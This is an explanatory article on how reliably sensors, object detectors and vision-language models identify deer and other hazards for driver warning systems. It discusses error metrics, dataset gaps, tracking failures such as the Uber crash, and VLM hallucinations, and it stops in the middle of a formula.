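# How reliably can language models identify animals and other hazards for driver warnings?

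## What is a driver warning system built on a language model?

A driver warning system monitors the road and alerts the driver to hazards. For years, cars have had simple versions that chime when the car drifts over a lane marking or show a red symbol when the gap to the car in front closes too fast. Engineers design these alerts and set the rules that trigger them in advance. Newer systems, mostly prototypes, add a language model, which takes text as input and produces text. The model writes or selects a warning based on a description of the scene, so the driver might hear "deer on the right, slow down" instead of a chime. A language model that also takes images or video as input is called a vision-language model (VLM).

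A language model can warn drivers about the many road hazards that nobody thought to put on a fixed list of messages. A sentence can also give more information than a chime, such as what the hazard is and which side it is on. But the system can get each added detail wrong, for example by calling a deer a horse.

A driver warning system alerts the driver without being asked and leaves the steering and pedals to them. Cars also use similar technology for voice assistants, which respond only when the driver asks something, and for systems that brake or steer by themselves, which the law classifies by how much of the driving they take over. The same error has different consequences in each. If the software mistakes a bush for a deer, a warning system startles the driver, while an automatic brake may stop the car in front of a lorry.

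Some cars do more than warn the driver. *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, a page from a Volvo owner's manual, describes a camera function that detects large animals such as moose and horses and can in some cases alert the driver and help with braking. A 2025 upgrade to Volvo's EX90, an electric SUV, used the car's laser scanner to steer away from pedestrians and cyclists in the dark, according to Autocar's *Volvo EX90 finally gains key safety systems in major upgrade*. The system reviewed in King (2026), *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, goes further. It handles a route from point to point and lets the driver nudge the car through awkward spots.

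Language models can also be part of the driving software. *LANTERN* (2026) gave written hazard warnings to a vision-language model that plans the car's path. When the text placed the hazard 12 metres ahead, the model planned a stop. When the text placed the same hazard 100 metres ahead, the plan was much the same as with no warning. The test used only three video frames, but only the text changed between runs, so the warning caused the planned stop. A false warning would presumably have had the same effect.

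### From the deer to the spoken warning

If a deer is standing at the roadside at dusk, 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 90 km/h, the car will reach it in four seconds, covering 25 metres each second.

The camera takes several colour images each second. These show the animal's appearance, including its coat, legs and antlers, but the camera needs light, which is scarce at dusk. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures distance, direction and speed in the dark as well as by day, but gives only a crude outline. Lidar, the laser scanner, works in a similar way with pulses of light and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which software can recover a rough shape. Many cars don't have lidar.

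The object detector, a neural network, then marks objects in the sensor data and gives each a class and a confidence score. For the deer, it might return a box in the image with the label "deer" and a score of 0.62. The software discards any object that scores below a threshold set by the engineers. If the threshold is 0.5, it keeps the deer, but with a score of 0.45 the deer would have been left out of all later steps. Other software tracks the box from frame to frame and adds a distance, which it takes from radar or lidar or estimates from the image.

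In the simplest arrangement, the language model runs only after the detector. It receives a line of text giving the object's class, distance and side of the road, with an instruction to warn the driver in a few words. It writes a sentence, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. Speaking the warning takes about a second, during which the car travels another 25 metres. The language model takes no measurements of its own, so if the detector's label is "horse", the driver will hear about a horse even if the label is wrong.

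### Three ways to connect the sensors to the model

*Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (Choi, Lee and Tu, 2026) describes a prototype that uses this arrangement, in which a program writes the detector's output as text for a language model. The prototype, named Keep Yelling Assistant, reacts to other cars that cut in sharply, in a tone the driver has chosen beforehand, ranging from neutral or humorous to furious. It doesn't react to animals, but the same arrangement could also be used to warn drivers about deer.

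YOLOv8, a family of fast object detectors, finds the vehicles in dashcam video at 5 to 10 frames a second. A program logs the type, colour, position, estimated speed and distance of each one. It also works out a "projected reach time", the time the car would need to get to where the other vehicle is now:

PRT = d / (v + ε)

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle, v is the car's own speed, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when the car is stationary. For the deer, 100 metres divided by 25 metres per second gives four seconds. The program treats the vehicle with the shortest time as the threat. That vehicle's log entry goes to a language model along with the driver's choice of tone, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. Choi and colleagues tried ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 and Copilot as the language model.

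The log is a major strength of this design because an engineer can compare the spoken sentence with it. The prototype's sample replies show why this check is needed. One reply from ChatGPT-4o, which 41.6% of survey participants picked as the best in the "analytical" style, described a car that had changed lanes "without signaling" at a speed difference of over 25 km/h, and promised to slow down and keep a 50-metre gap. Turn signals are not among the variables that Choi and colleagues list for the log. The logged speeds are estimates from movement between video frames, and they warn against reading them as calibrated measurements. The assistant also has no control over the brakes. Participants were judging tone, fluency and fit, so a high rating did not show that the sentence was true.

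The second design has no log and gives the images directly to a VLM. An image encoder cuts each frame into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the words of its instructions. The model is not limited to a fixed set of classes, so it can in principle name an animal that no detector was trained on. However, it has to infer distance from the picture unless another sensor supplies it, and there is no intermediate record to check its sentence against. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a research example, VLAlert, which responds to each short run of frames by staying silent, continuing to observe or issuing an alert.

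In the third design, a small network called an encoder converts radar echoes, lidar points or the detector's list of objects directly into the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally for words, without first describing the scene in text. The language model can then use distances the radar has measured instead of estimating them from pixels. But people cannot read this input, so if the system wrongly warns of a horse, they cannot check the input to find out whether the encoder or the language model made the error. Training is also harder because it requires sensor recordings paired with descriptions, which are much scarcer than captioned photographs. As far as their makers have disclosed, none of the products and demonstrations described below works this way.

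The designs can also be combined. A VLM might receive the camera image along with a line of text giving the deer's distance as measured by radar.

### Misses, false alarms and wrong names

Suppose a car drives along 1,000 stretches of forest road at dusk, and a deer stands beside 50 of them. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| | Warning: "deer" | Warning: "horse" | No warning |
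|---|---|---|---|
| Deer present (50) | 36 | 4 | 10 |
| No animal present (950) | 12 | 8 | 930 |

The ten deer without a warning are misses. The 20 warnings on empty stretches are false alarms. The four deer that the system called horses are misidentifications, because it detected the animal but gave it the wrong class.

Recall is the share of real hazards that the system reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, here 36 of 60, or 60%. Testers may count misidentifications differently. A driver who hears "horse" will brake much as for a deer, so one tester might accept the four warnings that made this mistake, which raises precision to 67%. A stricter tester might count a deer as found only if the system names it correctly, which lowers recall to 72%. Two figures with the same label may therefore measure different things.

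Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system handles correctly, is the easiest figure to misread. It is 96.6% in the table, but a system that never gave a warning would score 95%, because 95% of the cases need no warning.

The same arithmetic works on real results. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) describes a VLM trained to warn drivers that a lane-keeping system, which steers to hold the car in its lane, was about to fail. The best version had an accuracy of 69.8%. Correct warnings made up 21.4% of the samples and misses 24.2%, which leaves 6.0% for false alarms and 48.4% for correct silence. Precision is then 21.4 / 27.4, or 78%, and recall is 21.4 / 45.6, or 47%, so most warnings were correct, but the system missed more than half of the failures. These counts also reproduce the paper's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 58.6%.

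Keep Yelling Assistant's detector also misses vehicles more often than it reports ones that aren't there. The small version of YOLOv8 had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 76.2%, so it missed nearly one vehicle in four. This was after the researchers had lowered its confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 to catch more small and half-hidden vehicles. The largest version reached a recall of 86.9%, but Choi and colleagues consider the small one good enough for nearby threats. That may be fair for their purpose, since the cars cutting in were on average only about 5 metres away by the system's own estimate, but a deer at 100 metres fills far less of the image.

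These figures count vehicles found, not warnings given. The study doesn't show how often the software would raise a false alarm, because all 20 videos contained a cut-in and the software assumed that every scene had one.

The choice of test footage can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Design and Simulation Evaluation of an Embedded Multi-Sensor ADAS Architecture*, Sapundzhi (2026) tested a more conventional collision warning system, also built on a YOLO detector, on 2,844 video sequences. Recall was 90.7%, and the false-alarm rate was 76% to 83%, depending on the settings. Sapundzhi does not consider that false-alarm rate reliable. Most of the clips show near misses, and the scoring program counted a warning as false if no crash followed.

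### What exists as of December 2026

Much of the work is still research on recorded or simulated scenes. Choi and colleagues have not yet tested their assistant in a moving car. In *VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving*, Ren, Zheng and Colley (2026) used a VLM to estimate a scene's risk and adapt the head-up display (the information projected into the driver's view) to that risk.

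Chip companies have demonstrated prototypes. Wong (2025) describes a ride in a car in *Large Language Models in the Car*, during which a VLM running on a single Ambarella chip produced text reports of objects and their state, such as a red traffic light. Ang (2025), in *Building an on-device multimodal assistant for automobiles*, describes a prototype from the chip designer Arm that warns the driver when the car is in a carpool lane with too few people aboard. The prototype used synthetic images and mock vehicle data, and it ran on a cloud server with about as much memory as a 2025 car. It took just under five seconds to process a spoken request to pair a phone, not counting the Bluetooth connection itself. A car at 90 km/h travels up to 125 metres in that time, and Ang notes that the model for images is slower than the one that handles such requests.

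Sony's system is closer to a real warning product. IT之家's *索尼全球首发“基于视觉语言模型的驾驶接管危险预警”，为驾驶员提供分级提示* (2026) reports that Sony presented it on 5 November 2026 at an import fair in China. It is meant for cars that already do part of the driving. A VLM analyses images of the road ahead and assesses whether conditions are near the edge of, or outside, the driving system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, light and weather that system was designed for. The driver then gets one of three prompts. Near the edge, the system tells the driver to get ready to take over. Outside the ODD but with no emergency, it guides the driver to take over. If an obstacle appears suddenly or the car's perception fails, it urgently tells the driver to take over at once.

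A deer stepping into the road would fall under that last level, however the model labeled it. Sony's team trained and checked the model on simulated scenes that included night, heavy rain and high speed. The team is now testing it on public roads in Suzhou with Tsinghua University's automotive engineers, and Sony is offering the technology to carmakers and suppliers. The report gives no error rates.

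Toyota has presented a large VLM, AI Vision Engine, that it plans to use in production cars. WardsAuto reports that the company intends it to be a core part of its next generation of driver-assistance systems.

Google's July 2026 demonstration drew attention because it took place in a car about to go on sale, the Volvo EX60. *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Sameer Samat, Google's president of Android, asked the Gemini assistant about landmarks outside the windscreen and got correct answers after a noticeable delay. Gemini receives the camera feed only after the driver asks a question, and the feed stops after the answer. Such a system cannot warn a driver about an unexpected deer, because the driver has to ask first. Google announced no plans for a wider release at the time, but Volvo Cars is bringing the ordinary Gemini assistant to models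 going back to 2020, starting with customers in the United States.

Volvo's large-animal alert is a different system, although it also comes in the EX60. Volvo Cars announced it on 26 August 2026 for the EX60, EX90 and ES90 in Europe, the United States and Canada, with timing that may vary by model. According to Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists*, a car's cameras and other sensors detect a larger animal, such as a deer or a sheep, on or near the road. The car uploads the position to a cloud service, which passes it to other connected cars nearby, and their drivers get a warning as they approach. A driver coming round a blind bend can learn of a deer that their own car's sensors could not have detected, but only if another car has passed first and the deer is still there.

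In Europe the alerts also use Data for Road Safety, a pool of hazard reports from several carmakers, mapping companies and road authorities in eight EU countries, according to The Next Web's *Volvo’s electric cars can now warn you about a deer* (2026). Volvo has not said where the data come from in North America. Åsa Haglund, the company's head of safety, told Autocar that drivers stop trusting a system if every second warning makes no sense to them, which is a precision of 50% as defined above. Haglund gave no figure for Volvo's alerts.

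These alerts probably don't use a language model. Volvo mentioned none in its announcement, and neither did Haglund in describing the system to Autocar. The task doesn't require one either. A detector has to classify an object as a "large animal", a computer has to send that class and a position, and the receiving car has to show a warning that Volvo's designers drew in advance. The driver sees only an alert symbol on the instrument panel (Zino, 2026, *Annals of Marketing*). Volvo has not described its detection software in detail, so it could include a VLM, but an ordinary object detector is much more likely. The system can still miss an animal or give a false alarm, but mistaking a deer for a horse would not change the warning, since both are large animals.

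## How do sensors and object detectors get an animal wrong?

A system can miss or mislabel a deer before any language model runs, and a model that receives only the detector's line of text cannot correct the mistake.

### What each sensor receives from a deer at dusk

At dusk a camera can gather more light with a longer exposure, but this blurs the picture when the car is moving, so engineers limit the exposure time. The cameras behind nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, expose each frame for at most 20 milliseconds, according to Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional*. A car at 90 km/h travels half a metre in that time.

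Distance removes even more detail. The nuScenes images are 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high. With the lens and image sensor that Scale AI lists, a deer one metre tall would be about 12 pixels high at 100 metres, and some VLMs shrink the image before processing it.

A deer can also blend into the road. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* describes dashcam footage in which a Tesla Model 3 appears to drive straight through a deer without braking. The driver said that the car was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies only on cameras. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, suggested that a small grey deer on grey tarmac, in line with the road markings, may have given the network few features to pick out. Mitra and William Riggs of the University of San Francisco also thought that the network might have been trained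 on too few deer in that position.

The nuScenes radars reach up to 250 metres, but Popular Science explains that radar cannot tell an old tyre from a living animal. A deer standing still is harder to separate from the background than a running one, because it has the same speed as the signs, barriers and trees around it. Radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects, since otherwise every signpost could set off an alarm.

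Lidar points spread out with distance. At 50 metres, the nuScenes lidar's 32 vertically stacked beams are more than a metre apart, and neighbouring points along one beam are about 30 centimetres apart. A deer standing side-on at that distance might reflect five points, all in one row. Usable returns end at 70 metres, so a car with this lidar would get none from the deer 100 metres ahead for another 1.2 seconds. The nuScenes recordings date from 2017 and 2018, and newer lidars are denser and reach further.

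A thermal camera detects the heat a deer gives off, so it needs no daylight. On a cool evening the animal appears as a bright shape against a dark background. The contrast is weaker when the road and rocks are still warm from the sun, or when a thick winter coat keeps the heat in. The image also lacks colour and coat markings, which makes a deer harder to tell from a pony. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera cannot sit behind the windscreen with the other cameras, and few cars have one.

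### A class list without deer

An object detector can't label a deer correctly, even in a sharp picture, if it has no class for deer. Many YOLO detectors come trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Ten of these are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Deer, moose and kangaroo are missing, so a detector used unchanged can't label any of them correctly.

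For each candidate box in the image, the network computes a raw score for every class on its list. Many detectors then turn the raw scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i, and pᵢ is its share of the total over all classes. The shares always add up to one. Suppose a very small detector knows three animals and has a "background" class for boxes that hold no object. It processes two frames of the same deer, first in full view and then with grass over its legs. The scores are invented:

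| Class | Raw score, full view | Share | Raw score, legs hidden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2.0 | 58% | 1.2 | 38% |
| Cow | 1.0 | 21% | 1.0 | 31% |
| Background | 0.5 | 13% | 0.5 | 19% |
| Dog | 0.0 | 8% | 0.0 | 12% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software misidentifies the deer as a horse in the first frame and misses it in the second, because the raw score for "horse" fell below the threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would keep the "horse" in both frames, but it would also let through more boxes with no animal in them.

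The 58% is only the horse's share among the classes on the list. It isn't the chance that the animal is a horse, because the right answer isn't on the list.

YOLOv8 scores each class separately with a sigmoid function, so its scores don't have to add up to one. An unfamiliar animal, such as a deer, can therefore score low on every class. This makes it easier for the detector to miss the deer than to mislabel it, but it will still do one or the other.

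In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), YOLO drew a good box around a fish, which is also absent from the 80 classes, but labelled it "person" with a confidence of 0.27. The researchers' explanation tool highlighted the upper part of the fish, which suggests that the network had matched its red colour to hair. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) found that most such errors involve objects that look alike. Detectors confused sharks with aeroplanes, coins with clocks and rhinoceroses with elephants.

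Adding deer to the list and training the detector on pictures of them helps, but a deer unlike those in the pictures can still score too low. *Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a YOLOv8 detector trained to find marsh deer in drone photographs. It worked best with a confidence threshold of 0.26. When the researchers tried it on Pampas deer, which are paler underneath, it found some of them only with the threshold near 0.1. The Pampas deer photographs were also not taken from above, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the coat and how much to the camera angle. A car driven from one country to another could encounter both different species and different scenery.

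A longer species list also creates new errors. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tested a model with extra British species on its list, using images from camera traps, which are wildlife cameras triggered by animal movement. The model labelled 7.6% of roe deer as fallow deer, a species that did not occur in the test images. More seriously for a driver, it reported an animal in 29.7% of the empty images, compared with 11.3% for the model with the shorter British list. This happened partly because the first stage passed boxes with no animal in them to the classifier, which then labelled them as animals.

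Detectors can also disagree about whether a picture contains an animal. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), two YOLO models that can name African species detected no animal in several images where another detector, MegaDetector, found one. The images included a jackal at night, a gemsbok in haze and an eland partly behind grass. The researchers picked the images by hand, so they illustrate the kinds of misses that occur but not how often. MegaDetector's detections do show that the images contained enough information to find the animal.

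### Too few animals to learn from

Unlike COCO, road datasets consist of pictures taken from cars, but they contain very few animals. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 1,166,187 labeled boxes, of which 787 (0.07%) are animals. Cars have 493,322, over 600 for each animal box.

The 787 boxes probably represent far fewer individual animals. The annotators labelled two frames per second, so a dog in view for ten seconds would account for 20 boxes. If every animal stayed in view that long, the whole dataset would contain about 40 animals. Only 5,385 lidar points fall on animals, or about seven per box.

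Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over the examples. If only one box in about 1,500 holds an animal, ignoring animals barely raises that total. Engineers can correct for this by showing the network the rare examples more often or giving them more weight, but neither method adds images of deer that the cameras never recorded.

Researchers often leave animals out of the classes they use. For its detection contest, *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset of the same name, merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, leaving ten classes, none of them animals. A detector can therefore win that contest without detecting a single animal. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) left animals out of a related image set because they were infrequent. *SalienDet* (2023) did the same, even though its purpose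 was to find objects of unknown classes. The objects it treated as unknown were things like trucks and traffic cones.

One of the public datasets from Waymo, the robotaxi company, has only two classes for animals, "Ground Animal" and "Bird". If a warning system used these classes, confusing a deer with a horse would not change the warning, just as it would not change Volvo's large-animal alert.

A lack of examples can also produce a wrong label with high confidence. In 2023, a Carnegie Mellon University team, with help from Honda's 99P Labs, searched for rare objects in driving scenes. The team used a network to classify each lidar point, and marked a frame as unusual if at least 30% of its points had a confidence below 0.5. This method assumes that the network assigns low confidence to unfamiliar objects. But in one scene, the network detected a cat as two pedestrians with high confidence.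 Any threshold that removed this error would also have removed real pedestrians. The team traced the error to the imbalance in the training data and the lack of unexpected objects in public road datasets.

### Detectors that take words as input

After the cat, the Carnegie Mellon team switched to Grounded SAM, which includes an open-vocabulary detector. This kind of detector looks for whatever objects a user types in, such as "deer, moose, kangaroo", instead of using a fixed list. It turns each name and each region of the image into a list of numbers, then scores how closely they match. A developer can add an animal by typing its name, without collecting new pictures or retraining the network.

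The method still depends on what the network learned about that word. In *Zero-Shot Object Detection* (2018), an early attempt, a detector with no zebras in its training data called them cattle or horses. It had linked "zebra" to "giraffe", a word with a related meaning, but that link carried no information about stripes. Modern versions learn from far more captioned pictures, and deer are common animals, but pictures of deer from behind, in poor light and at 100 metres, are probably much rarer.

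Evidence on how much these detectors help is thin. *COCO-O* (2023) showed the output of five detectors on unusual pictures of COCO's classes, including cartoon figures. GLIP-T, which uses language in this way, was more accurate than the other four, but detectors still struggled with severe haze, blur and very poor light. Detectors with a larger vocabulary can also still miss small objects. *DASH* (2025) used a detector to look for objects as specific as mountain bikes and taps. The detector missed bikes that were tiny in the image, even with the threshold lowered to 0.1.

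The detector still needs a threshold and still has to choose among similar names. If the user types "deer", "elk" and "horse", all three may match the same blurred shape. If the user leaves out "deer", the detector may again return "horse". Software with an unlimited vocabulary can also return a name that is specific but wrong. For a toy car, the tagging software in the Carnegie Mellon project returned "Toy vehicle" and "Model car", but also the name of a full-size Mercedes sports car. The project gives no accuracy figures for the new version, so we can't tell how often it would have identified the cat correctly.

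### Losing track of a moving animal

Even if a detector labels an animal correctly in one frame, the tracking software has to get the animal's distance and path right for the warning to be useful.

Volvo's animal detection system had trouble judging the distance to kangaroos in Australia. Matthews (2017) reported that the 2017 S90 and XC90 had Large Animal Detection, which monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou. The system used the ground as a reference point. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and then closer when it landed.

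Simple geometry produces the same effect. If a camera is at height h above a flat road, software can estimate the distance of an object from how far below the horizon its feet appear. If the feet are actually at height a above the road, the estimate becomes:

estimated distance = true distance × h / (h − a)

If the camera is 1.4 metres high and a kangaroo 50 metres away has its feet 0.7 metres off the ground, the kangaroo appears to be 100 metres away. When it lands, it appears to be 50 metres away again. This is a simplified version of the problem, because Volvo did not publish its method.

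The Drive explained that Volvo had not found the fault in Sweden because it had tested with moose, which stay fairly level with the ground as they move. Just Auto, which described the affected cars as self-driving prototypes, reported that Volvo had been testing in an Australian nature reserve since late 2015 and expected to find a technical solution. These reports are from 2017 and don't show how Volvo's current cars perform. The same geometry applies to a deer on a bank. If its feet are 40 centimetres above the road, this simple method would place it at 140 metres instead of 100, and the car would seem to have 5.6 seconds to reach it instead of four.

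A change of label can do more damage than a wrong distance. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes this sequence:

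| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
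| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software assumed she was travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

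The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, out of concern about false alarms, so the operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo later simulated the car's factory-fitted collision warning, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving, and found that, assuming ideal sensors, it would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

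The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone, not the classification errors. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

The deer in the softmax example could cause the same trouble, because a small change in its raw scores would switch the label from horse to cow. If the tracker restarts at each switch, a deer walking towards the road may appear to be standing still beside it. Keeping the tracking history when the label changes solves much of this, as does grouping horse, cow and dog into a single "animal" class for tracking.

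Missed frames also delay the warning. Suppose a tracker reports an object only after three consecutive detections, to avoid false alarms from a single bad frame. At 10 frames a second, this takes at least 0.3 seconds. If the detector finds the deer in a random 60% of frames, the average wait is about 0.9 seconds, and the car travels 23 metres in that time. Some other checks that can save time, such as reacting to any obstacle whatever its class, don't need a label.

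### Animals close to the car or under it

Forward-facing sensors do not cover the area just below the bumper or the space under the car. A cat sheltering there when the driver starts the engine will not appear in their images, so even the best detector will miss it. The same gap harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco when another car threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, and the robotaxi dragged her about six metres. Riggs told Popular Science that the robotaxi had no camera underneath and that nobody had thought that someone could end up there.

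The Chinese carmaker BYD has applied to patent a method of detecting living creatures under a vehicle. China's patent office published the application on 12 June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). When the driver switches off the car, a camera photographs the space underneath. The software compares later images with this reference and examines only the areas that have changed. It then looks for features that indicate whether something alive is there, and in what condition.

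Looking first for what has changed under the car avoids part of the class-list problem, because that step doesn't require recognizing a cat. It also excludes fixed parts such as the suspension and the battery case. But shadows, brightness, debris and mud can change too, and Star News Korea lists them as reasons this space is harder to monitor than the cabin. The software is meant to filter out dirt and small debris, according to Ubergizmo's *BYD Patents Under-Car Animal Detector; No More Accidents!* (2026). A filter that is too strict could also remove a kitten curled up in leaves, but loosening it too much will cause false alerts about the leaves.

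The system could also miss an animal that is already under the car when the camera takes the reference image, because it could treat the animal as part of the normal background, at least until the animal moves. None of the reports gives error rates, and Miami Herald's *New Safety Tech Could Help Cars Spot Animals Hiding Underneath* notes that a patent filing doesn't guarantee that the system will reach production.

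## What errors does the language model add?

A language model can add its own errors to those of the sensors and the detector. Which errors it adds depends on whether it receives text or images.

### What the sentence leaves out

Suppose the deer is now 78 metres ahead, and the detector has both "horse" and "deer" on its list. It gives the animal a score of 0.46 for horse and 0.41 for deer. The threshold is 0.3, as for Keep Yelling Assistant's smaller detectors, so the software keeps the box and writes a record for the language model:

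| Class | Confidence | Distance | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.46 | 78 m | Right |

The language model turns the detector's output into "Horse ahead on the right". The driver can't tell from the sentence that the detector gave almost the same score to another animal.

The record has room for only one class, so the software dropped the score for deer when it wrote the record. It also dropped the tracking history, which may have shown the label switching between horse and deer several times over the past second while the box moved steadily towards the road. The language model did receive the confidence, but left it out of the sentence. Some systems don't give the language model the confidence at all. The fields that Choi and colleagues list for Keep Yelling Assistant's log don't include it, so the language model can't report how uncertain a detection is.

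*Multimodal Large Language Model Framework for Safe and Interpretable Grid-Integrated EVs* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2025) tests this design on three scenes from Brazilian city streets. Its prompts include the confidence of each object, such as 0.55 for a car 26 metres away on the left. In the busiest scene, the prompt lists 13 objects with confidences from 0.73 to 0.90, but GPT-5's alert doesn't mention confidence.

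The alert is also 63 words long and would take about 25 seconds to say aloud. One of its warnings is about a bicycle 11 metres ahead, and at 32 km/h the car would cover that distance in just over a second.

GPT-5's alert said pedestrians were on both sidewalks, which the prompt did not establish. The prompt gave only the share of pixels showing pedestrians and the share showing sidewalk in each half of the image, and people standing in the road could have produced the same numbers. The alert may well be right, since pedestrians are usually on sidewalks, but the guess would be dangerous if they were in the road.

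In this prototype, a wrong label can also make the distance wrong. The software estimates distance from the height of the detector's box:

d = f × H / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is the height of the box in pixels, and H is the real height that the software assumes for the class, such as 1.7 metres for a pedestrian. None of the three scenes contains an animal, but suppose the software assumed a height of 1.6 metres for a horse and labelled a deer one metre tall as a horse. If it placed the deer at 78 metres, the deer would really be 49 metres away, and the car would reach it in two seconds instead of three. The language model couldn't spot the error, because nothing in the record contradicts the distance.

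Engineers can keep more of this information. In the warning system in *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025), the record for each person includes how many frames they were visible in, their path, and how their distance and speed changed over time. *CRUISE* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates for the camera, lidar and radar to the language model's prompt. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a robot's planning software receives probabilities instead of one fixed description of the scene, and looks for a plan that still works if the most likely description is wrong. Similarly, a driver warning such as "Large animal on the right, moving towards the road" could still be useful if the system has misidentified the species. It also includes the animal's movement, which matters more to the driver than the species.

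### How small the deer becomes

A VLM that receives the camera image doesn't depend on the detector's record, but the deer may be very small in that image. If a camera covers 60 degrees and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, its focal length is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. A deer 1.5 metres long, standing side-on 80 metres away, is then 1,663 × 1.5 / 80, or about 31 pixels wide.

Many VLMs shrink the image first. In an image 448 pixels wide, the deer is only about 7 pixels across and, if it is a metre tall, about 5 pixels high. The image encoder's patches are often 14 pixels on a side, so the deer covers less than a fifth of one patch. The encoder's output for that patch will mostly describe grass and hedge. If the deer lies across the edge between two patches, each patch contains even less of it.

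The deer would not be as wide as a full patch until it was about 42 metres away. At 90 km/h, the car covers that distance in 1.7 seconds.

Some newer models accept much larger images, but their default settings may not suit the task. In *From Cloud to Edge*, Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh (2026) built a system that warns drivers about potholes, and tested whether a VLM could grade the damage from small cut-outs of the road image. By default, the software turned a typical cut-out of 116 by 121 pixels into only about 72 visual tokens, the units a VLM receives an image in. It put no limit on the full road scenes, which had seven million pixels. The researchers enlarged the cut-outs to at least 336 pixels on the shorter side and shrank the scenes to at most 1,536 pixels. Enlarging a cut-out spreads its existing detail over more tokens, though it adds no new detail.

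The same approach could help with the deer. If the software cuts a 448-pixel square from the original image around the detector's box, the deer stays 31 pixels wide and spans more than two patches. But this only works if the detector has found something. Otherwise, the software would have to cut the whole image into about 15 such squares and process them all, which takes longer.

Poor images also make a VLM more likely to describe things that aren't there. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted plenty of hallucinations to test the method in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, so they shrank nuScenes images to about 400 by 300 pixels, a quarter of their original width.

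### Guessing from what usually goes together

A VLM writes its answer one piece of a word at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to come next given the image, the instructions and the words so far. It learned these likelihoods from large amounts of text and captioned pictures. When a deer is clearly visible, the VLM's choice of words depends mostly on the image, but when the image shows a brown smudge beside a forest road at dusk, the choice depends more on what captions of such scenes usually mention. The VLM may then mistake a bush for a deer.

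*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes a driving model that reported a construction zone where there was none. Training may encourage such errors. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), training driving models on language rewards answers that match common patterns in language over answers that match what the camera recorded.

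The same habits can make a model miss a real animal in an unlikely place, such as a deer in a multi-storey car park. *ORIC* (2025) tested VLMs on scenes that contained an unexpected object or lacked an expected one. The models often missed obvious objects or reported ones that weren't there.

A model can identify everything in an image correctly and still give a wrong answer, such as a false alarm. Zhou (2026) showed this in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, using 355 pairs of construction site images. Both images in a pair showed the same worker and excavator, with the worker close to the machine in one and well clear of it in the other. Two small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to choose between "hazard" and "safe".

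Both models usually gave the closer worker a higher hazard score, in 79% and 73% of the pairs. Yet Qwen called 74% of the distant scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. Zhou could also work out from the models' internal activations whether the worker was near or far, so the information was there. It just had too little influence on the answer. Zhou writes the hazard score as a sum:

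S = b + Δr + ε

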